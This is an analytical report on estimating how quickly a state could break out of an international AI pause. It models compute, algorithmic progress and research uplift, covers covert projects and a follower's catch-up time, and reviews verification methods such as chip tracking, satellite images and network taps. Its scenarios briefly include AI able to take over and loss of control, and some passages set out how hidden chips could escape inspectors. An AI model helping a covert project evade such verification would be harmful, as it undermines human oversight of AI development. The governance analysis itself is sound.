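METR has also run a test that does not depend on company data. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people had made 82 improvements that together gave a 33-fold speed-up. METR estimated that each further 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. The models started from a record set in March 2026, when people had already found most of the easy improvements,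 so the test may underestimate what AI can do on a newer problem. METR based its estimate of the human cost partly on interviews with only two contributors.

### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can check a follower's progress better than a leader's, because anyone can download and test open-weight models, and their release dates are public. Their training compute is less certain. The MIRI researcher had to correct several errors in Epoch AI's database that had raised the estimated rate to 200-fold.

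Public tests reveal much less about the leader. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running AI models for research and little on the training compute of models since 2024. The headcounts they found do not separate researchers from other staff.

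Outsiders can still look for an acceleration in the models that companies release. Ho and colleagues tested a method for this on simulated data. It detected a sudden doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months if the acceleration affected every model, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations with no acceleration. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method caught all of them, only about 40 percent of alarms would be correct. On real data, they found that the pace had almost doubled in the spring of 2024.

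This method would not help much against a breakout, because a state racing in secret would keep its best models to itself. Inspectors would need access to the companies, where they could ask for staff lists, research budgets, and records of how many chips run coding agents for the company's own researchers. A 100-fold increase like the one OpenAI reported would show up in such records unless the company could disguise the work as service to customers.

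Measuring uplift itself would take experiments. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of how much more productive a more capable AI makes researchers. They also want to know how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. Companies could test this by giving teams random amounts of both, but they think this would be expensive. The cheapest substitute they suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But under an agreement, those managers would know that a low answer made their country's breakout time look longer.

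## Combining the inputs into one estimate

An analyst can combine chips, methods and research uplift in one sum. Suppose a program needs G times more effective compute than went into its best model to reach the threshold. Extra chips supply a factor of C at once, so better methods have to supply the rest, G/C. If methods improve by a factor of a each year at the normal pace of research, and AI speeds research up by a factor of u, methods will have improved by a^(u × T) after T years. Setting this equal to G/C and taking logarithms gives the breakout time:

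T = ln(G/C) / (u × ln a)

In this invented example, a program is a thousandfold short of the threshold (G = 1,000) and can gather ten times as many chips as it used for its best model (C = 10). Better methods must supply the remaining factor of 100. If methods improve sixfold a year and AI gives no uplift, the program needs ln(100) / ln(6) = 4.61 / 1.79, or 2.6 years. The other rows use different values of a and u from the range that researchers have published.

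| Yearly gain from methods (a) | Research uplift (u) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1 | 2.6 years |
| 6-fold | 2 | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 2 | 0.6 years |

The 0.6 years in the last row could only be a catch-up time, because the 60-fold rate comes from followers. Using that row for a leader would give a breakout time less than half as long as the sixfold rate implies.

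The sixfold rate comes mostly from models built before AI was much use to researchers. A rate measured in 2026 would already include some uplift from AI, so multiplying it by u would count that uplift twice and make the breakout time too short.

In the formula, all of C arrives on the first day and no chips are added later. If the program's chips also grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for worldwide sales, the 2.6 years would fall to 1.7. A final training run the size of Grok 4's, using half a million chips, would add about a month.

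### Where the formula goes wrong

Nobody knows G, but comparing past models can give a feel for its size. Berg and Ho describe a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP as 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, which puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25. Grok 4 used about 25 times that. If methods improved three- to sixfold a year over the 28 months between the two releases, they would add a factor of 13 to 65, so Grok 4 had roughly 300 to 1,600 times GPT-4's effective compute. A G of 1,000 therefore means a jump about as large as the one from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Whether another such jump would produce AI that can do research unaided is a guess. If that requires an idea that scale does not supply, G is undefined.

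Because the estimate depends on the logarithm of G, errors in G have a limited effect. At a sixfold annual rate with no uplift, a tenfold error changes the estimated breakout time by 1.3 years.

The yearly gain a is not a constant either, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this dependence in its strongest form. Spending on compute drives algorithmic progress, so METR's time horizon has to grow in proportion to compute. A freeze on chips would then eventually freeze progress, and the formula would give a date for a breakout that never happens. The model assumes that software progress can't sustain itself, so it isn't evidence against that possibility.

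The AI Futures Project takes a middle view. It estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion, the stage at which AI rapidly improves itself, go about five times as fast, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If the same rule held from the start of a breakout, extra chips would speed up research as well as allow bigger training runs, and the 2.6 years in the example would shrink to about six months. That speedup is probably too large for a program whose research still depends on people, since more chips don't give it more people.

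Research uplift also changes along the way. Suppose u is 1 for the first half of the distance in the example (a factor of 10) and 4 for the second half. At the sixfold rate, the program needs 1.3 years for the first half and 0.3 for the second, or 1.6 in all. Using today's uplift throughout would give 2.6 years, and using the average of 2.5 would give 1.0. The average gives too short an estimate because the program spends most of its time in the slower first half.

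### Plan A's covert project

The most detailed published estimate of a covert project is in Plan A, the joint-pause scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in about 2030 if nobody intervenes. In one branch of Plan A, China signs the agreement but secretly runs a program on about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide. That program reaches TED-AI in 2043 and superintelligence in 2044.

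One reader was baffled that a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially when the agreement makes nearly all research public. The full agreement starts in early 2030, and superintelligence arrives in 2031 in the branch where countries race instead. One of the scenario's creators replied that compute is a key driver of progress, and the covert project has far less of it than a normal one. He accepted that it was an open question how much the project would learn from others. Limiting that learning was a main reason for having Plan A advance AI by adding chips while holding back new methods, which, unlike chips, can leak.

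The fivefold rule gives a way to check his answer. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the modellers puts the covert project's compute at about 30 times less than the leading companies had before the deal. By the rule, that makes research about 11 times slower, so a year's work takes about 11 years. The scenario allows 14 years, perhaps because the pause starts earlier than the reader thought. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, another reply on behalf of the Plan A project places the start a year before AI can automate coding.

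The 14-year estimate is not a mistake, but it depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. The project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80 percent range, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents before accounting for the chance of detection. The table applies the fivefold rule across the range and assumes that the 30-fold comparison refers to the 500,000 chips, which would give a leading company about 15 million.

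| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of a leading company's | Time to do one year of its work |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1/75 | 20 years |
| 500,000 | 1/30 | 11 years |
| 1,500,000 | 1/10 | 5 years |
| 2,800,000 | 1/5 | 3 years |

The high end of the range is plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent would be 3 million chips, although many of those would be worn out or lost.

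The assumed relationship between chips and research speed matters as much as the number of chips. If ten times the chips made research only 2.5 times as fast, the project with 500,000 chips would need 4 years instead of 11. Nobody has tested this speedup or the one behind the 11-year estimate.

Other objections would move the estimate in opposite directions. One commenter on *AI 2040* believed that chips mostly break after about five years, which would badly hurt a project that has to last 14 and can't buy replacements. Another thought the research community would probably discover a learning method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough. By one reader's figures, a human brain does roughly as much computation as one H100, so even the hidden chips could run a million brains' worth of computation if someone knew how. Someone defending the project replied that people have long thought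 about brain-like designs without success, so such jumps must be rare. That seems right for any given year, but a 2 percent chance each year would add up to about 25 percent over 14 years.

The modellers put the chance of a covert project reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent. They do not claim much certainty and say their team had differing intuitions about this part of the work.

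### Why the published figures differ

The forum proposal from September 2026 put full self-improvement one to two years away at current rates, while Plan A's figure is 14 years. Most of the difference comes from compute. The proposal's figure is for a leading company with all its compute. If that work went 11 times slower, it would take 11 to 22 years, a range that includes Plan A's figure. The thresholds also differ, since the proposal stops at AI that can improve itself and the Plan A branch continues to superintelligence.

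Forethought works out the opposite case, in which Plan A collapses and a country uses its declared chips. Plan A lets the world's compute grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Under the fivefold rule, that growth would shorten a year-long intelligence explosion to two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040.

A racing country with no agreement is in between. Hamamoto reports one estimate of this kind in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's creators, expects about a year between an AI that automates coding and one that could take over.

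| Estimate | Chips | Distance covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum proposal | A leading company's | 2026 models to full self-improvement | 1 to 2 years |
| Lifland, race | A leading company's | Automated coding to AI able to take over | About 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, covert branch | 500,000, hidden | Models of about 2030 to superintelligence | About 14 years |
| Forethought, deal fails in 2033 | 100 times the 2030 stock | The intelligence explosion | 2 weeks |
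| Forethought, deal fails in 2040 | 10,000 times the 2030 stock | The intelligence explosion | About a day |

The last three rows all describe the same agreement. Breakout time under Plan A depends on which chips the state would use, so an estimate needs to specify them.

### How such forecasts have held up

All these estimates depend on forecasts of AI progress, and forecasters have changed their minds a lot. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI research becomes automated in 2027. In its later scenario, *AI 2040*, this happens in 2030. Hamamoto explains that the dates came from different people. Each was the year by which one person, Kokotajlo for the earlier scenario and Thomas Larsen for the later one, gave even odds of this happening when he began writing. The three-year difference therefore doesn't show how much either person's forecast changed.

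The forecasters' own medians are more informative. When the team finished *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. By November 2026, Kokotajlo and his current colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The milestones are not identical, but someone who relied on the co-authors in 2025 would have expected the milestone in six to ten years, and a year and a half later the same group expected it in about one.

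Mowshowitz thinks the group has a strong record. He calls *AI 2027* remarkably accurate so far and notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Plan A, ranked second of 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest. That record is a good reason to take the group's forecasts for the next year seriously, but it is weaker evidence about the last stretch before the threshold, because no forecast of that period has yet been tested.

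Trends have been more reliable than predicted dates. The recent fall in METR's doubling time would shorten the 30-month example based on GPT-5.6 Sol by only 3 months. But as Whitfill and colleagues stress, the trend comes from years in which companies kept adding chips. An agreement that capped chips would end that growth, so a forecast based on the trend could then fail even if it had been right every year before.

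Forecasts of construction do much better. Colossus 2 probably reached a gigawatt only one to four months late.

### How to state the result

A single number would mislead, so an analyst should give a range, a lower bound and the input that affects the estimate most. The example with G = 1,000, C = 10, a = 6 and u = 2 has a breakout time of 15 months. The table varies one input at a time over invented ranges meant to be plausible.

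| Input | Range tried | Breakout time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Missing effective compute (G) | 100 to 10,000 | 8 to 23 |
| Factor from extra chips (C) | 30 to 3 | 12 to 19 |
| Yearly gain from methods (a) | 10 to 3 | 12 to 25 |
| Research uplift (u) | 4 to 1 | 8 to 31 |

Using the worst value for all four inputs gives a breakout time of under two months, and using the best gives more than seven years. Neither is likely, because all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each range has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the combined 80 percent range is about 6 to 42 months. The analyst could then tell a minister, "Breakout would take about 15 months, with a one in ten chance of less than 6, mainly because we don't know how much AI is speeding up their research."

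The errors are probably not independent. If AI turns out to be good at research, u will be high and a may be as well, which would push the lower bound down to about 5 months.

Uplift accounts for about half of the uncertainty in this example and the chip count for about 7 percent. Counting every chip perfectly would hardly narrow the range, while measuring uplift exactly would raise the lower bound from 6 months to nearly 8. The formula understates the importance of chips, however, because it ignores their effect on the speed of research. For a covert project, the chip count matters more than uplift, and the number of hidden chips alone moves the estimate between 3 and 20 years. An analyst should therefore report open and covert breakout separately and give the main source of uncertainty for each.

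The same arithmetic can set a target. In the example, the central estimate is 2.7 times the lower bound, so a government that wanted a 90% chance of at least a year would need a central estimate of about 32 months. That is within the forum proposal's target of two to three years. Forbidding any extra chips would raise the example program's central estimate only from 15 months to 23. To reach 32, its permitted models would also have to be a factor of about 16,000 below the threshold instead of 1,000.

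## How the estimate changes while an agreement is in force

A program that is 32 months from the threshold on the day of signing would probably be closer to it a year later, even if both sides kept every promise. Chips would keep arriving unless the agreement stopped deliveries, and researchers would keep learning.

The combined formula shows roughly how fast the estimate changes. The example program starts about 15 months from the threshold. Suppose its stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of worldwide sales, and the methods it could use improve threefold a year.

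| What grows during the pause | Breakout time at signing | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| Chips | 15 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Methods | 15 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Both | 15 months | 9 months | 2 months |

The program trains no new model in those two years, so tests of its best model would give the same score throughout.

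### Gan's model of catching up

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the same effect for a follower's catch-up time. His follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, his term for the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If the leader halts, the time the follower needs to draw level is:

Catch-up time = ln(1 + q) / δ

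Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and q is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt.

Take a follower six months behind, with a q of 3.9:

1. Let its own research add 1 point of capability a month. Diffusion then adds 3.9, for a total of 4.9.
2. A six-month lead at that speed is 6 × 4.9, or 29.4 points.
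3. Diffusion closes 3.9 of those 29.4 points in a month, so δ is 13.3 percent.
4. Catch-up time is ln(4.9) / 0.133, or 12 months.

| Months after the leader halts | Gap left, in points | Follower's speed, in points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.0 |

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model, taken from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. That paper estimated that the United States led China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Nobody has measured q directly, so Gan worked backwards from those estimates to find it. To give the same 12 months, q would have to be 15.8 for a four-month lead and 1.4 for an eight-month lead.

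### The effect of more chips

Gan then has both countries obey a pause while their compute doubles every six months. He assumes that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research would go twice as fast after a year. He also lets research speed up as the follower's models improve. If the follower secretly resumed work at different points in the pause, its catch-up time would be:

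| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The gap between the two countries' models is the same in every row. The simple formula accounts for most of the fall in catch-up time. After a year, the follower's own research would add 2 points a month instead of 1, while diffusion would still add 3.9, so q falls to 1.95 and catch-up time to 8.2 months. After two years, catch-up time is 5.1 months. If the starting lead is four or eight months instead, catch-up time is 7 to 9 months after one year and 4 to 7 after two.

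The rate of chip growth matters more, and doubling every six months is fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock grows about 2.2-fold a year, compared with Gan's fourfold. If spending stopped growing, a country would still get more compute each year as chips became cheaper, a gain that *Slowdown After 2028* puts at 1.4-fold a year. The table applies the simple formula to each rate.

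| Growth in the follower's compute | Catch-up time after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 8.2 months | 5.1 months |
| 2.2-fold a year | 9.7 months | 7.7 months |
| 1.4-fold a year | 11.0 months | 10.0 months |
| None | 12 months | 12 months |

These figures are for a follower that uses all its usual research chips. A covert project with a tenth of them would do its own research about a third as fast, and its catch-up time at the start of the agreement would be about 19 months. Growth in the declared chip stock would not speed it up unless some of the new chips were diverted to it. An open breakout could use every new chip immediately.

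### Rivals that are more alike

A follower that does more of its own research catches up sooner, because the progress from that research does not slow as the gap closes. Gan tests this by keeping the lead at six months and replacing diffusion with the follower's own research.

| Share of progress from diffusion | Own research compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
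|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 0%, equal compute | 1.00 | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

The top row is Gan's main case, and it may overstate the leader's advantage. Under his rule for compute, research at 13 percent of the leader's speed needs less than 2 percent of the leader's compute. Epoch AI's estimates of where AI chips have gone imply that China has about 14 percent as much compute as the United States, which would allow research at 37 percent of the American speed. That is close to the third row, where the catch-up time is about 8 months at the start and 5 after a year. National totals are only a rough guide to what each country's best developers use, but the error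 would have to be large for the 12-month figure to hold.

Rivals at the same level have no gap to close, so for them Gan calculates how long a secret program would need to open a decisive lead. Let D be the size of that lead, in months of full-speed progress from the paused level, and let p be the number of months the pause has lasted:

Breakout time = 12 × log₂(1 + (2^(D/12) − 1) / 2^(p/12))

The term 2^(D/12) − 1 is the amount of research the lead requires, and 2^(p/12) is how many times faster the program can do it after p months of chip growth. If a 12-month lead is decisive, breakout time is 12 months at the start of the agreement, 7.0 months after one year (12 × log₂(1.5)) and 3.9 months after two (12 × log₂(1.25)). If a six-month lead is enough, breakout time is 6.0 months at the start, 3.3 after one year and 1.7 after two.

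The same formula can describe a breakout by the leader. Gan fixes the leader's time at 12 months in his main example, then shows that it would fall to 7.0 and 3.9 months if it also shrank as compute grew, which is faster than the follower's catch-up time falls. Under those assumptions, a follower worried about the leader's breakout would lose its reassurance before the leader did.

### How far to trust the model

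The paper's sole author, an economist who used Anthropic's Claude to check the algebra and write the simulations, calls the inputs illustrative, but the downward trend does not depend much on them. When he doubled the length of the full-speed run from automated coding to TED-AI, from 18 months to 36, catch-up time after two years rose only from 5.74 months to 5.80. The trend requires only that compute grows and that the follower can turn it into research.

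The value of catching up is much less certain. Gan assumes that a temporary lead matters in itself, for example because a country could use it before either side reached TED-AI. He needs this assumption because the follower's lead doesn't last in his own simulation. A follower that secretly resumes work on the first day of a 36-month pause passes the leader's frozen level after a year, but a leader that waits out the pause and then restarts still reaches TED-AI first, in month 39.6. If only reaching TED-AI first matters, the follower's breakout fails even though nobody responded to it. Gan's analysis of monitoring is based on these times, so it depends on the same assumption.

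### What the model leaves out

Compute might grow more slowly than Gan assumes, since companies that cannot train new models have less reason to buy chips. Most of the other factors Gan omits would shorten breakout time.

Research on methods changes the estimate most. Scher and colleagues point out that if methods improve threefold a year, inspectors have to watch groups of chips a third as large each year to get the same protection. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Methods can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold. One discovery of that size would shorten the example program's 15-month breakout time by more than six months.

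A ban on using new methods would not keep breakout time from getting shorter if research continued. Under Plan A, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and the international body in charge decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought objects that a country could break out by adopting all the banned methods almost at once. As chips and published methods accumulated, more countries would also become able to break out quickly, so an analyst who began with two breakout times might have to track five or six.

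New open-weight models could also appear during a pause. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks that Chinese AI poses to American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of strong open-weight systems. In the invented case of Countries A and B, a new open-weight model published at level 60 would cut B's breakout time from 44 months to 40.

Cheaper chips would help a covert project most, because it can spend only as much as it can hide. If the compute a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year, the same budget buys more than five times as much after five years.

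Safety research may also raise capability. Gan assumes that both countries continue it throughout the pause and that it adds nothing to capability. AI Futures Project expects most research to contribute to both safety and capability. It modelled a rule that companies spend 25 percent of their compute on safety, and assumed that this work would help capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on them directly. Gan's leader normally spends 50 percent on capabilities, so 5 percent is a tenth of the usual amount, which under his rule for compute gives about a third of the usual speed. On those assumptions, a year-long pause would contain almost four months of normal progress.

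Companies could also prepare for the end of a pause without breaking it. AI Futures Project notes that they might generate and store training data in advance.

### Levers that would restore the time

Capping chip stocks does the most to keep the leader's breakout time and the follower's catch-up time from shrinking, because growing compute shortens both. If compute does not grow, catch-up time in the simple formula stays at 12 months. The cap would have to cover new factories as well as new data centres.

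Under a cap on compute, AI might advance through better methods instead, and these can leak to covert projects. Plan A lets compute grow for that reason. Forethought accepts this argument against a cap and adds another. With plenty of compute, companies can run large models whose reasoning people can read, and these are probably safer than smaller models that reason in a form nobody can follow.

Forethought still leans towards starting with a cap, because governments can allow more chips later but would struggle to remove them. That seems right, because chips in use have owners and customers, and Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls. Rodriguez and Cox write that in Plan A, countries limit growth with tradable compute permits, and the proceeds pay for a dividend to citizens at a time when few Americans have jobs. A government that relied on that income would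 find it hard to cut the number of permits.

The two governments would also disagree about where to set the cap. Forethought puts the US share of the world's AI compute at 80 percent and China's at 8 percent before Plan A begins. Under the plan, those shares become 35 and 20 percent by 2040. Beijing would have little reason to accept a freeze at the initial ten-to-one ratio, while Washington would resist anything close to equality. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their advantage in compute.

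AI Futures Project thinks that if governments had prepared nothing, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. That would stop training and experiments, but it would also stop services that people and companies depend on, so it could only be a stopgap.

Deleting models moves the starting point for a breakout back only once. It works best against thieves, because a developer that keeps the recipe can train the model again. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years 500,000 H100-equivalents could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in less than four days instead of 33. Companies would give up their best products for a delay that shrinks as the pause goes on, and they would probably oppose deletion unless the agreement also limited their chips.

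Lowering the permitted level has a similar effect and can be repeated. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their training limits after the agreement took effect. To keep the example program's breakout time at 15 months while chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, the parties would have to cut the effective compute behind permitted models 7.5-fold every year. Leading developers recently increased their effective compute by that much in about seven months. After two years of pause, people would therefore be using models more than a year behind those they had at signing, and users would object as much as companies.

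In Gan's model, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads adds 2.9 months to the follower's original catch-up time of 12 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as tighter export controls might, adds 1.5 months. He does not estimate what either would cost.

Companies could slow diffusion by guarding their models' weights and restricting distillation. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so they have room to improve. But ideas are harder to contain than weights. Google published the transformer in 2017, and Lawfare recounts how OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google.

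Secrecy also makes an agreement harder to check. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR researcher, argues that if all AI research were open, outsiders could see whether a company was following the rules. It concedes that this would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and erase much of the United States' lead. As a compromise, Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only with a great deal of compute, and designing software that runs badly on the chips a covert project would have.

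Slowing diffusion would do little to reassure the follower, which fears the leader's breakout. Washington would gain from it, and Beijing would see it as another attempt to hold China back. Chinese companies that publish their models would also have a commercial reason to object.

A fixed end date limits the problem but does not reverse it. If the leader is due to restart before a follower working in secret could catch up, the follower gains little by cheating. The table uses Gan's catch-up times to find the shortest pause that would give a follower time to catch up. It also gives his scenario's probability of a catastrophe (a disastrous AI failure or loss of control), which is 80 percent if both countries race.

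| Length of pause | Shortest catch-up time that still succeeds | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None, because the leader restarts first | 27% |
| 24 months | About 7.5 months | 7% |
| 36 months | About 4.2 months | 2.3% |

A shorter pause is therefore easier to protect, but it leaves less time for safety research. The probabilities depend on the assumption that the first country to reach TED-AI also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, a two-year pause lowers the risk only from 99 percent to 79 percent, so a long pause needs another justification.

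People who want a pause to last until AI is safe would resist a fixed end date. Scher and colleagues think making AI safe could take decades, and they would rather let leaders end a long halt early than extend a short one. Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody has learned to make advanced AI reliably do what people intend. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo doubts this problem will be solved in time. An end date that leaders could postpone would give less protection than a fixed one, because a follower might start cheating in the hope of an extension. On Gan's assumptions, if leaders extended a 36-month pause in its last month, the follower's catch-up time would already be under four months and still falling.

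## Comparing breakout time with the time to detect and respond

A breakout time of 15 months reassures a rival only if the rival could discover a breakout, agree on a response and carry it out in less than 15 months. The test is:

Breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a government would need four months to detect a breakout, two to decide on a response and three to carry it out, nine months in all. Against the example program, with its estimated breakout time of 15 months, the government would have six months to spare. But that estimate left a one in ten chance that the true breakout time was under six months, in which case the response would come more than three months too late.

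The response window is the breakout time minus the time needed to decide and act. In this example it is ten months, so a warning that arrives after that is too late to help.

### The test in nuclear arms control

American officials used a test like this for nuclear weapons. In May 1989 an interagency group assessed how to verify START, the treaty then under negotiation to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. According to Gan, the assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

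According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Inspectors therefore did not have to catch every violation. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) describes the purpose of verification under that treaty in much the same way. For AI, a violation would be significant if it made the breakout time shorter than the time needed to detect and respond. Hiding sixteen chips would not do that, but hiding one percent of America's chips might.

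In *Getting Out of the Starting Block*, Graybeal (1989) gave verification the slightly different aim of deterring significant cheating. Deterring a breakout can take far less monitoring than reliably catching one in time.

The START negotiators worked on verification alongside the limits. Each side relied on satellites and other national intelligence for the basic counting. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991), the two sides also exchanged data on their forces, agreed not to hide the radio signals from missile tests, and allowed twelve types of inspection and exhibition. They also continuously monitored the plants that assembled mobile missiles.

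Mobile missiles were a difficult case, presumably because they can move between counts. In *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Scowcroft advised President Bush to hold the American position on them until Congress had acted on his missile program and officials had resolved their concerns about verification. AI chips are much easier to move than missiles, so monitoring the factories makes sense for chips too.

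AI also changes faster than missiles did. Gan cites a 2023 paper by Mauricio Baker on lessons from nuclear verification for designing AI treaties. The paper stresses quick detection and rules that keep up with the technology.

### What could reveal a breakout

Most proposals start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that large-scale AI needs so much hardware that outsiders can monitor the hardware more easily than data or algorithms.

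*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. A state can use some of them, including satellite images, whistleblowers and monitoring of energy use, without the other side's consent. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think such methods can show a rival's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in computing and power, but cannot reliably show what its computers are doing.

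Satellite images are a useful check on official claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with company announcements. The two did not match, and the researchers concluded that nobody should rely on company statements, permits and official timelines alone.

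Power use can expose a large covert project but not a small one. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would draw about 420 megawatts, as much as a small city. Ten thousand would draw about 8 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory. Power use is also weak evidence of what a declared data centre is doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that it would be hard to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work by its power use if a government tried to disguise it.

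Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips themselves instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, so monitors can follow the chips from the factory. Inspectors could begin at once by counting the chips in data centres and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, chips could report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but engineers would first have to make the chips harder to tamper with.

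Finding out what the counted chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust. Engineers could also limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group could still serve customers but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. They also describe a secure processor, attached to each chip, that could check the chip's work against what the operator declared. They estimate that one version could be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years.

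Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, are another option. The Substack author nacicankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside it would probably have to start small and expand in phases.

People inside a project may be the best source on hidden work. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and note strong precedents. The number of reports depends heavily on the size of the staff. If each of 600 people on a covert project had a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in any year, reports would arrive at an average rate of 0.05 a month. If automated researchers reduced the staff to 60, the rate would drop to 0.005 a month, or about one report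 every 17 years.

Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements, which might replace some of the lost warning. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but it may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

| Method | What it can show | Needs the other side's consent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres | No | Now |
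| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Hidden projects | No | Now, but unpredictable |
| Counting chips, with cameras | Chips leaving declared sites | Yes | Now |
| Limits on links between chips | That groups of chips cannot train together | Yes | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors on chips | Whether work matches declarations | Yes | Up to two years for one version |
| Full checks on what data centres compute | Breaches of rules on training | Yes | One to five years, by different estimates |

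The estimates in the last row come from people who support this work. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years, and the blog's author has recommended grants to organisations developing it. nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop whose participants were still planning small demonstrations. One to two years therefore looks optimistic unless governments start paying for the work soon. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

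An agreement signed before then could still work, because inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology. But they would see more of each country's secrets, so governments may resist the methods that are ready first.

### Deciding and acting

Governments can have the evidence and still not respond. In the 1980s the United States detected a Soviet missile-tracking radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Americans then argued over what to do. Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* used the case to attack arms control, but it rightly notes that detection is not a response. A commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* argues that Plan A has the same problem, because people in charge could explain away the evidence. The commenter's longer critique, *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, praises the plan's rigour on anything inspectors can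 count.

Negotiators could shorten this stage by agreeing in advance which findings count as violations and what each side may then do. That would work if a roomful of chips went missing, but less well for a rumour about a secret laboratory.

The time needed to act depends on the response. A leader that catches a follower cheating can keep its lead by restarting its own program before the follower catches up. Restarting would not help a follower in the same way. In the invented case from the start of this report, Country A could break out in 16 months and Country B in 48, so if A broke out, B would need a response that slowed A down.
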